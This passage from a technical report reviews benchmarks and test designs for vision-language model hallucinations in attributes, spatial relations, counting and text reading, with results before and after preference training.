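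A metric also has to check that each attribute is assigned to the right object. *SC-Captioner* (2025) points out that an earlier metric, CAPTURE, matches attributes regardless of which object they describe. If the image shows a blue bus and a red car, a caption with a red bus and a blue car could get a perfect score for colour. *SC-Captioner*'s metric matches attributes only between the same or similar objects.

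Hallucination counts depend heavily on whether the judge has a reference description. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview judged one trained model's captions of 160 images twice, once with a human description of each image and once without. It found 1.52 hallucinations per caption with the description and 0.97 without it, and the number of captions with at least one hallucination fell from 111 to 77. Using the reference in the test before training but not in the test after it would therefore make hallucinations per caption appear to fall by 36%, even if the captions were identical.

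The judge's own mistakes can also hide an improvement. If $e$ is the true error rate, and $h$ and $f$ are again the shares of wrong and correct claims that the judge rejects, then

$$\text{measured error rate} = h\,e + f\,(1-e)$$

With $h = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, halving the true rate from 10% to 5% lowers the measured rate by only 22%, from 18% to 14%. For *ClaimDiff-RL*, three experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels for hallucinated and missing facts and found 87% of them correct. Gemini and GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately on how many hallucinations each caption had (rank correlation 0.54).

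Tests of fine details also need a label for claims that nobody can check. If the badge on a bus is too blurred to read, the image neither supports nor contradicts a claim about the bus's brand. The *ClaimDiff-RL* diagnostic counts a hallucination only when the image contradicts the claim, so a guessed brand could pass. Marking such claims as unsupported and reporting them separately is better for someone who needs to rely on the description.

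Ye and colleagues compared several measures with human ratings of 500 captions. The correlation with the ratings was 0.66 for DCScore, 0.35 for the claim check from RLAIF-V and 0.19 for FaithScore. When they replaced the detailed references with short COCO-style captions, DCScore's correlation fell to 0.55. These figures favour DCScore, but its developers ran the comparison. People rating overall quality may also reward coverage, which a check of accuracy alone doesn't measure.

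Saito and colleagues found that errors were most frequent in the second to fourth sentences of captions, perhaps because the first usually gives a general summary. If there is only time to check part of each caption, those sentences are a better choice than the first.

### Detailed-caption scores after training

Ye and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on preference data from five sources, including their own method, FeedQuill. They scored the resulting models with DCScore on DeCapBench, a set of 400 images with very detailed human descriptions. Higher DeCapBench scores and lower CHAIRs scores are better.

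| Preference data | CHAIRs | DeCapBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 24.50 |
| HA-DPO | 49.3 | 22.45 |
| POVID | 31.8 | 23.54 |
| CSR | 15.7 | 23.70 |
| RLAIF-V | 8.5 | 28.21 |
| FeedQuill | 5.1 | 34.52 |

With CSR's data, the share of captions with an invented object (CHAIR) fell by two thirds, but the detailed-caption score (DeCapBench) dropped slightly. So CHAIR can fall a lot without the description improving overall. With RLAIF-V's data, both measures improved. DeCapBench combines precision with coverage and doesn't score attributes separately, so the table can't show whether CSR's captions still contained wrong details or left more out.

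FeedQuill made the largest gain, and it also raised the newer LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score from 43.49 to 55.65. Its feedback checks single claims much as DCScore does, which probably helps it on this benchmark. FeedQuill also rewards captions that make more claims. When Ye and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the correctness reward alone, it scored only 25.21.

*ClaimDiff-RL* reports colour separately, for Qwen3-VL-32B. Fine-tuning on long captions lowered the model's F1 for colour from 74.4 to 71.0. Reinforcement learning with a judge that listed individual errors, including wrong colours, then raised it to 71.7 or 72.1, depending on how the reward combined those errors. Even direct feedback on colour therefore raised F1 by only about one point, leaving it below the original model's score.

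*ReLoop* (Yang, Li and Huang, 2025) reports a larger improvement on MiniGPT-4, an older model. Object hallucinations fell from 24.5% to 10.3% and attribute hallucinations from 7.3% to 4.0%, relative falls of 58% and 45%. The method uses consistency checks by frozen models instead of preference pairs. The result shows that both kinds of error can fall together, but the training data included deliberately altered attributes, so it doesn't show that training to reduce one also reduces the other.

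### Find out why the attribute is wrong

Preference training can plausibly correct some causes of attribute errors but not others, and a few extra questions help to tell them apart.

A model may guess an object's usual colour, for example by calling a green banana yellow. Tests can detect this by including objects in unusual colours. Preference pairs can discourage it if the rejected answer gives the usual colour when the image shows another.

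In other cases the model detects the right colour but attaches it to the wrong object. If a photograph shows a blue bus and a red car, one can ask the model whether the bus is red and whether it is green. A model that accepts "red" much more often than "green" is probably giving the car's colour to the bus. Feedback can correct this only if the labeller checks which object has which colour. The *FINER* scores don't measure this error separately, because a language model generated the false attributes without looking for properties of other objects in the picture.

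Low resolution is harder to fix, because training the language model can't restore detail that the image encoder has lost. If a model gets the pattern on a distant shirt wrong, cropping and enlarging the shirt is a simple test. If the model then names the pattern correctly, the original input probably lacked detail.

Material errors can persist even when the model has some of the information it needs. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal signals of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and recovered part of the missing material information. Wrong confirmations of a material fell by 10.8 percentage points, while wrong denials rose by 5.6. But when they trained the language layers with DPO and kept the vision encoder frozen, wrong confirmations rose by about 2 points. Training one shared adapter for the visual side made the model answer "no" to everything.

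DPO may help more when it can also change the vision encoder. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) reports that DPO beat ordinary fine-tuning on hallucination and captioning benchmarks, and explains this by a more detailed training signal reaching the encoder. It doesn't give separate results for attributes on those benchmarks. Still, it's worth checking whether a trained model's encoder was frozen, particularly if the model's remaining errors concern materials or small details.

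## Test spatial relations and counts

A model can correctly answer every question about whether an object is present and still get positions and counts wrong. It only has to recognise a bus and a shop to say that an image contains both. To say that the bus is left of the shop, it must also locate them and get their order right. To count buses, it must tell them apart without missing any or counting one twice.

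LLaVA-1.5-7B answers 82 to 87% of POPE's questions correctly. But on CompHall, the three-option benchmark from *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, it chose the right position 28.4% of the time and the right count 30.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Across 200 images, the same study found no link between a model's CompHall accuracy on an image and the rate of object hallucination on that image (correlation about −0.05). A weak link could still exist, because each image had only a few questions and all the hallucination rates came from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

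### Three benchmarks for relations

| Benchmark | Size | Question formats | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Bench | 11,651 questions, 4,034 images | Yes/no | Relations anywhere in the image; relations between two marked objects |
| Reefknot | 21,880 questions, 11,084 images | Yes/no, multiple choice, open | Spatial relations; actions |
| MMRel | About 22,500 questions, photographs and generated images | Yes/no, open | Spatial relations; actions; comparisons such as size |

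*Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduced R-Bench. It has 7,883 image-level questions about whether a relation occurs anywhere in the picture, and 3,768 instance-level questions about only two objects, marked with red and green boxes or coloured masks. On samples where the correct answers were half yes and half no, LLaVA-1.5 got 71.2% of image-level questions right but only 53.2% of those with boxes, where it answered yes 92% of the time. It scored 78.3% on existence questions about the same images.

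Wu, Ji and colleagues trace many of the errors to three kinds of co-occurrence in the training data:

- Two relations often occur together. Shown a person holding a hair dryer without using it, the model answers that she is drying her hair.
- A subject often goes with a relation. Shown a cat in a soccer uniform, the model agrees that a "soccer player" is kicking the ball, but answers correctly when the question says "cat".
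- A relation often goes with an object. The model confuses riding a bike with walking one, though it easily tells a bike from a motorbike.

In the first and third cases the model recognises the objects, so feedback that checks only objects has nothing to correct. Training that reduces invented objects might still help somewhat, because both kinds of error arise when the model relies on what usually goes together. But models see fewer examples of relations than of objects. COCO captions average 3.6 object words and 1.3 relation words, and only about a fifth of the relation words are spatial.

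Positions and actions need separate scores. *Reefknot* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls relations such as "on" and "behind" perceptive and relations such as "eating" and "watching" cognitive. *MMRel* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) limits its spatial questions to left, right, on or over, and under. It makes the false version by swapping the objects, so "the dog is left of the cat" becomes "the cat is left of the dog". For actions, it uses a plausible alternative, such as baking a cake instead of eating it, because a model can reject a swapped version such as "the cake eats the man" without looking at the image.

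The table gives the share of wrong answers. Guessing would give 50% on yes/no questions and 75% on Reefknot's multiple-choice questions.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B, spatial | LLaVA-1.5-7B, actions | GPT-4o, spatial | GPT-4o, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot, yes/no | 37.7% | 34.0% | 32.6% | 26.3% |
| Reefknot, multiple choice | 68.1% | 51.0% | 40.9% | 11.5% |
| Reefknot, open | 52.9% | 54.6% | 42.7% | 48.8% |
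| MMRel photographs, yes/no | 49.6% | 32.3% | 40.9% | 20.3% |

Zheng and colleagues write that spatial errors are consistently 10% more common than action errors, but their results are less uniform. On open questions, LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o both did worse on actions than on spatial relations. The gap between spatial and action errors is clearest on MMRel. The published accuracy and recall imply that LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to 75% of the true spatial statements and 74% of the swapped ones, so its answers said almost nothing about which object was on which side. GPT-4o answered yes to 98% of the true statements and 80% of the swapped ones.

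Newer models do better, though by how much depends on the test. In *When Relations Break* (Shin, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 correctly answered 95.4% of Reefknot's multiple-choice questions about actions but only 74.1% of those about spatial relations. Among open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 66.1% and InternVL3.5-8B 71.4% on MMRel with all relation types combined, compared with 59.0% for the older LLaVA-1.5 (Wu, Wang and Cai, 2025, *ChainMPQ*).

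A single model can get very different spatial scores on different tests. *SpatialThinker* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 82.2% on the relation questions of CV-Bench, a benchmark of counting and spatial questions. The same model scores no more than 51% on CompHall's spatial questions. CompHall's questions come from templates and nobody checked them by hand, so some of the errors it records may be due to faulty questions. A comparison of a model before and after training should at least use the same test both times, and preferably repeat the comparison on a second test.

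### Relation scores after preference training

Few studies have tested preference-trained models on these three benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that MiniCPM did best among the open models on Reefknot because its training included a method like RLHF-V, but this is a guess, since they had no version of MiniCPM without that training. On MMRel, a MiniCPM model scored 76.5% on actions in photographs but only 52.9% on spatial relations. *P²-DPO* (2026) reports a gain of 8.5 points in AMBER's relation F1 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but those questions are about contact, not left and right.

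The most useful comparison comes from *VaPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025), which tested publicly released versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on CV-Bench. According to *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count* (2026), CV-Bench's questions cover counts, spatial relations, which object is nearer the camera, and relative distance. The table lists these scores alongside the object-hallucination rates that Lee measured for public versions of the same models.

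| Model | CHAIRi in Lee's test | CV-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (base) | 14.4% | 62.1% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 62.0% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 61.1% |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 59.8% |

RLAIF-V cut the rate of invented objects by three quarters but scored 2.3 points lower on CV-Bench. The test has a few thousand questions, so a drop of that size could be due to chance. Still, the score shows no improvement, even though RLAIF-V's labeller also judged claims about positions and numbers. The published total combines the test's four kinds of question.

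The CompHall study is a more controlled test of transfer between error types, although its training used neither AI feedback nor questions about existence. The study used different sets of questions to train each model to score the correct answer above two wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on CV-Bench's spatial-relation questions after this training.

| Training questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Idefics2-8B |
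|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| Attributes, counts and part–whole | 57.6% | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| Spatial only | 64.5% | 87.1% | 68.7% |
| All types | 60.8% | 85.9% | 69.8% |

Training on everything except spatial relations did not improve spatial accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 and added two or three points for the other models. Training on spatial questions alone added far more for both LLaVA models. It also raised counting accuracy by about 4 points for LLaVA-NeXT and Idefics2, but not for LLaVA-1.5. Some transfer between question types therefore occurs, but it is small and varies with the base model.

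These figures average over both orders of the answer options. With only CV-Bench's own order, LLaVA-1.5's gain looked twice as large and Idefics2's disappeared, because each model is biased towards a particular option when its confidence is low.

### Methods that change attention

Some methods reduce hallucination without training, by changing how the model processes the image while it answers. Their results are relevant to whether object and relation errors share a cause, but they can't show what preference training does.

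In *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) started from relations rather than objects. They changed the verb in a question, for example from "hold" to "ride", and recorded which attention heads (the parts of the model that control which parts of the input it focuses on) responded most. When the model answers a new question, their method finds the image regions those heads focus on, leaves out regions that unresponsive heads also focus on, and increases the model's attention to the rest.

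With the new method, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on R-Bench's instance-level questions rose from 60.85% to 75.19% for spatial relations and from 62.94% to 74.46% for actions. These gains are probably much less impressive than they look, because "yes" is the right answer to 2,896 of the 3,768 instance-level questions. A program that always answered yes would score 77% on the full set, and all four models tested with the new method scored close to that on the spatial questions, between 75.2% and 77.4%.

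The action results allow a direct check because Qin and colleagues also published F1 for them. R-Bench calculates F1 for "yes" answers, so the formula used earlier to recover the share of "no" answers on AMBER gives the share of "yes" answers here. Its first term, the error rate divided by 1 − F1, rose from 0.371/0.266, or about 1.40, to 0.255/0.150, or about 1.70. The second term depends only on the questions, so the share of "yes" answers must have risen by about 30 percentage points, which could account for most or all of the gain.

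MMRel is a better test because it has equal numbers of yes and no answers. On MMRel's photographs, accuracy on spatial relations rose only from 50.3% to 54.6%, still close to guessing. Accuracy on actions rose from 71.1% to 78.1% while the model answered yes less often, so that improvement looks real. The method was built for actions, but it also helped a little with objects, raising accuracy on POPE by 1.6, 1.3 and 0.7 points for random, popular and adversarial questions.

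In *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest*, Gong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later tested the same method on Reefknot's yes/no questions. LLaVA-1.5's spatial errors fell from 37.7% to 37.1%, and its action errors fell from 34.0% to 33.0%. These small gains are consistent with the suspicion about R-Bench, although the researchers were promoting a competing method.

They also gradually increased LLaVA-1.5's attention to the whole image. F1 on POPE, which tests whether the model can tell if an object is present, rose steadily, by 3.11 points in all. But the score on Reefknot, which tests whether it can tell how objects are related, rose slightly at first and then returned to about where it had started.

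Methods designed to reduce object hallucination give similar results. Nie and colleagues tested three of them on LLaVA-1.5, and accuracy on spatial relations in photographs was 50.8% to 51.5% with them and 50.5% without. One of the three, VCD, compares the model's predictions with those it makes for a noisy copy of the image. In Qin and colleagues' tests, VCD raised POPE accuracy by 0.4 to 1.3 points but lowered accuracy on MMRel's action questions from 71.1% to 64.7%.

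### Counting with and without an object detector

In *GroundCount*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested five small recent models on PhD, a benchmark of yes/no questions that scores counting separately from objects, attributes and positions. All five were worse at counting than at recognising objects. The researchers then ran an object detector, YOLOv13x, on each image and added its output to the prompt as a list. Each entry, such as "person 2 upper-center: 0.93", gave the object, its number, its rough position and the detector's confidence.

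| Model | Object questions | Count questions | Count questions with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 89.6% | 67.4% | 74.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | 88.5% | 74.7% | 81.3% |
| R-4B | 87.9% | 73.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 87.7% | 69.4% | 75.6% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 70.3% | 64.0% | 62.5% |

The gains suggest that part of the problem is telling the instances apart, since the list does that for the model. The detector alone, which uses no language model, scored 72.8%, higher than three of the five models did without the list.

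The list didn't help every model. InternVL3.5-1B got worse, perhaps because the list disrupted how it rechecks its own reasoning, but it recovered 4.8 points when Chen and colleagues removed the confidence values. When they lowered the detector's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, which let in more false detections, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 16.9 points compared with the original list. They also fed the detector's internal features into Ovis2.5-2B. The best of the four versions reached 78.0%, less than with the plain list, and two did worse than the unaided model.

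Evidence on counting in preference-trained models is limited and mixed. HSA-DPO improved on AMBER's number questions, while HA-DPO got worse on MME's count questions. CV-Bench combines counting with other skills. None of these results shows whether a trained model can give the right number when the question doesn't suggest one.

### Why open counting questions are harder

A yes-or-no question such as "Are there five buses?" gives the model a number to accept or reject, so guessing gets half of such questions right. If the photograph shows three buses, a model with a vague impression of "three or four" will answer correctly. "How many buses are there?" requires the exact number, and the same impression will often give the wrong answer.

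Larger counts are harder because the model has more chances to miss an object. Suppose it detects each object independently with probability $p$ and never counts anything twice. It then counts $n$ objects correctly with probability $p^n$. If $p$ is 0.95, that is 86% for three objects, 60% for ten and 36% for twenty.

Accuracy in real models falls less smoothly. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that several models count two to four objects reliably, but then their accuracy drops suddenly at particular numbers. LLaVA-1.6's accuracy fell from 87% to 66% at five objects, and LLaVA-OneVision's from 89% to 48% at seven. The paper suggests that models count some numbers of objects less accurately because of their training data. A test with many photographs of seven objects could therefore make a model look much worse than a test with many photographs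 of six.

*Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that on CountBenchQA, which uses open questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B gets 42.2% of counts exactly right and Qwen3-VL-8B gets 88.0%. Recent models still do poorly on harder tests. In one set of results from *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B gave the exact number 32.2% of the time and was off by 6.1 on average. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was exact less often, at 25.2%, but its average error was smaller, at 3.8. Exact accuracy and average error can rank models differently, so it's worth reporting both.

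Models may also now be weaker at counting than at spatial relations. In the CV-Bench results from *SpatialThinker*, GPT-5 scores 94.5% on spatial relations and 68.3% on counts, and Qwen3-VL-30B scores 92.1% and 65.9%. A newer model may therefore have little room to improve on simple left–right questions but plenty on counts.

### A short test for both

The same photographs should go to the model before and after training.

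The tester should ask each version of the model to name the objects in question, and keep only the photographs where both versions get them right. If a trained model leaves an object out of its list, the tester should ask about that object directly. The tester should also record how many photographs are excluded. For relations, each scene should contain exactly one of each object, clearly separated, so that "left of" has one meaning.

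**Swap left and right.** Ask both questions about the original photograph, then mirror the photograph and ask them again. If the bus stands to the right of the shop, the correct answers are:

| Question | Original | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|
| Is the bus to the left of the shop? | No | Yes |
| Is the bus to the right of the shop? | Yes | No |

A photograph should count as correct only if all four answers are right. Random guessing passes 6% of the time. A model that always answers yes or always answers no never passes, and neither does one that relies on where buses usually stand. The test should exclude photographs with visible writing, because mirroring reverses the writing. Rotating the image by 90 degrees is not a substitute for mirroring. When Shin and colleagues rotated MMRel's images this way, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 58.8%, but the rotation also moves an object from the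 left of the picture to the top, so the old answer no longer matches the picture.

**Actions need a separate test.** It should keep the two objects the same and change only the verb to an equally plausible one, such as "a man pushing a bike" instead of "a man riding a bike". Half the statements should be true and half false.

A counting test should use equal numbers of photographs for each count from one to ten, and ask "How many buses are there?" without suggesting a number. Where possible, it should ask again after cropping the photograph so that one bus disappears completely. The right answer falls by one while the rest of the scene hardly changes, so a model that guesses a typical number for that kind of scene will give the same answer twice. The results should show exact accuracy and average error for each count, because a gain on photographs of two or three objects can hide a loss on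 photographs of eight in the overall score.

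## Test the reading of text in images

Errors in text are easier to score than errors in colour or position, because the right answer is an exact string of characters. It takes more work to find out why a reading is wrong, since three different failures can look alike in the results:

- The letters are too small, blurred or hidden to read, and the model guesses.
- The letters are readable, but the model replaces the word with a likelier one, for example MOTEL for a sign that says MMOTEL.
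- There is no text at all, and the model invents some, for example a name on a blank shop sign.

Feedback on object existence doesn't directly discourage any of these errors. A labeller that checks only objects doesn't notice when a model reads MILL CAFE as HILL CAFE, as in the bus example. It also accepts "a shop sign that says BAKERY" when the sign is blank, or a guess at a number plate too blurred to read.

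Such training could still help indirectly, because a model that relies less on what usually appears in a scene might replace fewer unusual words.

### Readable words that models replace

Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Semantics Mislead Vision* that models read ordinary words on signs correctly but often fail when a small edit makes the word meaningless. For example, the models read MMOTEL as MOTEL and PULLa as PULL.

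The TextHalu-Bench benchmark has 1,730 samples from seven public datasets and emphasizes isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. One task asks the model to list the words in the image. The other is multiple choice, with wrong options that look similar to the correct text, make more sense than it or appear elsewhere in the image. The score is the average F1 of the two tasks. People scored 96.8, GPT-4o scored 45.3, LLaVA-1.5 scored 21.4 and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 48.3. Some samples have faint or partly hidden text, so a model can score low because letters are illegible as well as because it replaces words.

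To explain the errors, Liu and colleagues looked at the successive layers of the language model. For each wrong answer they took the first wrong token and the correct token in its place, and calculated how strongly each layer $\ell$ favoured the wrong one:

$$S_\ell = \frac{P_\ell(\text{wrong})}{P_\ell(\text{wrong}) + P_\ell(\text{correct})}$$

They also measured how much of each layer's attention to the image fell on the text. Layers that attended more to the text favoured the wrong token less, with rank correlations between −0.68 and −0.80 for two models on three benchmarks.

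Their remedy needs no training. It uses the model's attention to estimate where the text is, picks the layer that attends to that area most, and mixes 10% of that layer's output into the final layer's. The TextHalu-Bench score rose from 48.3 to 53.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 46.5 to 50.6 for Mini-Monkey, another small model, but only from 27.9 to 28.5 for LLaVA-NeXT. The researchers attribute this small gain to LLaVA-NeXT's weak text recognition. That is plausible, because the method can only use letters that some layer has already recognised. Fine-tuning Mini-Monkey on about 10,000 images with edited text raised its score by only 1.0 point.

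The remedy also raised Qwen2.5-VL's POPE score from 85.9 to 86.7, so reducing errors in reading text may also slightly reduce hallucinated objects, which is the reverse of the effect this report is about.

The attention explanation is not settled. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) examined Qwen3-VL-4B layer by layer and found that rewriting depended on how far an edit shifted the model's internal representation, not on how much attention the edited word received. It also compared 15 systems in English, Chinese and Korean. Conventional optical character recognition (OCR) software rewrote almost nothing, vision-language models specialised in OCR rewrote more, and general-purpose models rewrote the most. Altering about 5% of the characters raised errors on the unaltered text by up to 7.3 times, so a test on documents should score the unaltered words too.

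*LLaVA-Read* (2024) reports the same contrast on OCRBench, a collection of text-reading tests. PaddleOCR, a conventional OCR tool, read 49 of 50 meaningless strings but only 40 of 50 regular words. Without its OCR tool, the LLaVA-Read model read 28 of the meaningless strings and 46 of the regular words.

### Current models still rewrite

*When VLMs Trust Context* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 15 recent models on 781 generated images. Each image shows a misspelled word in a scene that suggests the usual spelling, such as "dolphiin" beside a dolphin. Each model is prompted to give only the text inside a red outline. An answer counts as exact if it matches the printed letters, as rewritten if it gives the usual spelling, and as other if it does neither. The table gives results for six of the models, with the rewriting rate under moderate blur in the last column.

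| Model | Exact | Rewritten | Other | Rewritten, blurred text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.8% | 9.0% | 1.3% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 12.2% | 2.8% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.1% | 19.5% | 2.4% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 62.2% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 48.5% | 37.9% | 13.6% | 47.4% |
| InternVL3-38B | 32.3% | 58.5% | 9.2% | 60.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct rewrite equally often, but the Qwen model makes over seven times as many other errors. Reporting only one kind of error would hide that difference.

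Reasoning before answering didn't help the Qwen models. At two sizes, the Thinking versions rewrote the printed text 17 to 18 points more often than the Instruct versions. At the largest size, both rewrote it about equally often. In one case, the 8B Thinking model repeated the printed "uher" in its reasoning and then answered "usher".

Cheng and colleagues then covered everything outside the outline with grey, leaving the target's pixels unchanged. Rewriting fell from 29.6% to 11.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 12.2% to 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cropping and enlarging the target helped Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking even more, raising its exact readings from 47.5% to 86.9%. The model could therefore read the letters in most of these images, and much of its error came from how it used the rest of the picture. The images are a deliberate stress test, so these rates don't estimate how often the models misread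 ordinary signs.

### Damaged documents and a reward for leaving gaps

When part of a word is illegible, the right response is to leave a gap. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, built a benchmark for this called KIE-HVQA, with 400 test questions about documents such as identity cards and receipts. They blurred or covered some of the characters in each answer and sorted all the characters into three groups:

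- clear characters, which the model should copy;
- partly hidden characters that a person can still recognise, which the model should report as unclear but include in its answer;
- unrecognisable characters, which the model should replace with a space.

Suppose the letters t and i in "Beautiful" are completely covered. If each covered letter is transcribed as one space, the correct answer is "Beau", two spaces and "ful". A model that answers "Beautiful" has guessed the word correctly but reported two letters that are not visible in the image. Guessing covered digits in an identity number the same way would produce false digits.

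The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples of reasoning about damaged text, then trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward compares three strings with the correct ones: the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final answer. Let $d(a,b)$ be the edit distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn $a$ into $b$. The similarity of two strings, and the reward built from it, are:

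$$s(a,b) = 1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

$$\text{reward} = c_1\,s_{\text{unclear}} + c_2\,s_{\text{clear}} + c_3\,s_{\text{final}}$$

Here $|a|$ is the length of $a$, and the constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ set the weight of each part. For the final answer above, "Beautiful" gets a similarity of 7/9, or 0.78, while the version with two spaces gets 1.

The similarity of two empty strings is defined as 1, so when there are no characters to report, the model gets full credit for an empty answer and 0 if it supplies any characters. An empty answer scores 0 whenever the correct string has characters, so the model can't get full credit by always declining. With a reward for clear characters alone, the score on unclear characters was 44.2, compared with 61.3 for the full three-part reward.

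The trained model averaged 58.05 on KIE-HVQA, and GPT-4o averaged 30.21. He et al. describe this gap as an improvement of about 28 points in hallucination-free accuracy. But the score is an average of string similarities, so the gap doesn't mean that 28% more answers were free of invented text. Fine-tuning alone reached 52.20, and reinforcement learning added about 6 points. The model had also been trained on the benchmark's unusual answer format, while GPT-4o had not.

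Training hardly changed how well the model read ordinary text. On three parts of OCRBench, the trained model scored 180, 179 and 183, compared with 181, 181 and 182 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. So training can teach a model to leave gaps for illegible text without making it noticeably worse at reading legible text.

### Why exact text can be checked by a program

A program can calculate this reward by comparing the answer with the correct string. An open description has many acceptable wordings, so another model, which can make mistakes, usually has to judge it. Exact text also allows partial credit. In a small training experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave 0.8 for an exact match and up to 0.2 for similarity. Under that rule, MILL gets 1 on the MILL CAFE sign and HILL gets 0.15, since three of its four letters are right.

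They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 300 pairs of clear and blurred images. Exact readings rose from 67.9% to 81.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, then to 82.4% after reinforcement learning with this reward. As in the KIE-HVQA study, most of the gain came before the reward was used.

The method also needs images with known text. Researchers can generate signs or damage legible documents, but they still have to decide which damaged characters count as readable. For KIE-HVQA, other vision-language models made many of those decisions, so their errors can affect the reward.

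### Text scores before and after hallucination training

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether training against invented objects also improves text reading. Its method, SENTINEL, uses feedback only on whether the objects mentioned are in the image. The model writes several versions of a sentence, a parser extracts the objects, and two detectors look for them in the image. Training favours sentences whose objects both detectors find over sentences with an object that neither finds. The table gives the share of Object HalBench responses with an invented object and the accuracy on TextVQA, which tests text reading.

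| Base model | Invented objects | TextVQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.7% → 4.3% | 58.2% → 58.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.0% → 3.3% | 61.2% → 61.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 15.3% → 5.0% | 59.4% → 59.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 13.7% → 4.0% | 63.6% → 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 15.3% → 2.3% | 78.3% → 78.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.3% → 4.8% | 82.2% → 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.0% → 4.7% | 77.7% → 77.7% |

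Invented objects fell by 66 to 93%, while TextVQA accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for two of these models when trained with a different loss, but it reused SENTINEL's training data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Other methods lowered the TextVQA score. Sarkar and colleagues found a statistically significant drop after HA-DPO, and the SENTINEL study's comparison shows a drop of about the same size. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score also fell from 58.2% to 56.6% after POVID and to 55.1% after RLAIF-V. RLAIF-V's drop is about twice as large as HA-DPO's, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop is also surprising, because RLAIF-V's training prompts included TextVQA questions and its text score on RefoMB rose slightly.

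One possible reason is that TextVQA expects a word or short phrase, and training on longer answers may have changed how the model responds. On MM-Vet, where GPT-4 grades open-ended answers, RLAIF-V's text score barely changed, from 23.3 before training to 23.4 after. But TPO, which builds preference pairs from better and worse versions of each topic in an answer, lowered that score to 15.4 and TextVQA accuracy to 55.3%.

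The flat TextVQA scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because LLaVA's default prompt for the test includes text that an OCR system has already extracted from the image (*Cobra*, 2024). The model can sometimes copy the answer from that text. The SENTINEL study followed LLaVA's evaluation setup. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, LLaVA-1.5's TextVQA accuracy was only 46.0%, possibly because the prompt lacked the OCR text.

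TextVQA also consists mostly of clear, meaningful words, which a model can partly guess. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar criticism of many OCR benchmarks, where a model can score well on clean modern documents by predicting likely language. Qwen2-VL-7B's 82.2% leaves little room to improve, since people scored 85.0% in *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (2019), which introduced TextVQA. These results make a large gain on everyday text questions unlikely, but they don't show whether a trained model still misreads MMOTEL as MOTEL.

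### A test with familiar words, altered words and blank signs

A direct test uses the same sign in three versions and gives them to the model before and after training:

| Sign | Correct answer | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| MOTEL | MOTEL | Character errors; answers of "no text" |
| MMOTEL | MMOTEL | Character errors; answers of MOTEL; answers of "no text" |
| Blank | No text | Any reading at all |

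The prompt should ask the model to copy the text exactly as printed and to answer "no text" if there is none. It shouldn't include OCR output or suggest a reading. MME's text questions suggest a reading. For example, one shown in *Inverse-LLaVA* (2025) asks whether the phone number in a picture is "0137 556 6363". The correct answer is no, so a model that leans towards "no" gets it right without reading the number.

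For the two signs with text, the usual measure is the character error rate:

$$\text{CER} = \frac{\text{total edit distance}}{\text{total number of printed characters}}$$

If an image shows MMOTEL and the model answers MOTEL, it makes one error in six characters, a character error rate (CER) of 17%. If it did this to every six-letter altered word, the CER for those words would still be only 17%, although every word was wrong. The share of altered words that the model changes to their usual spelling should therefore be reported separately.

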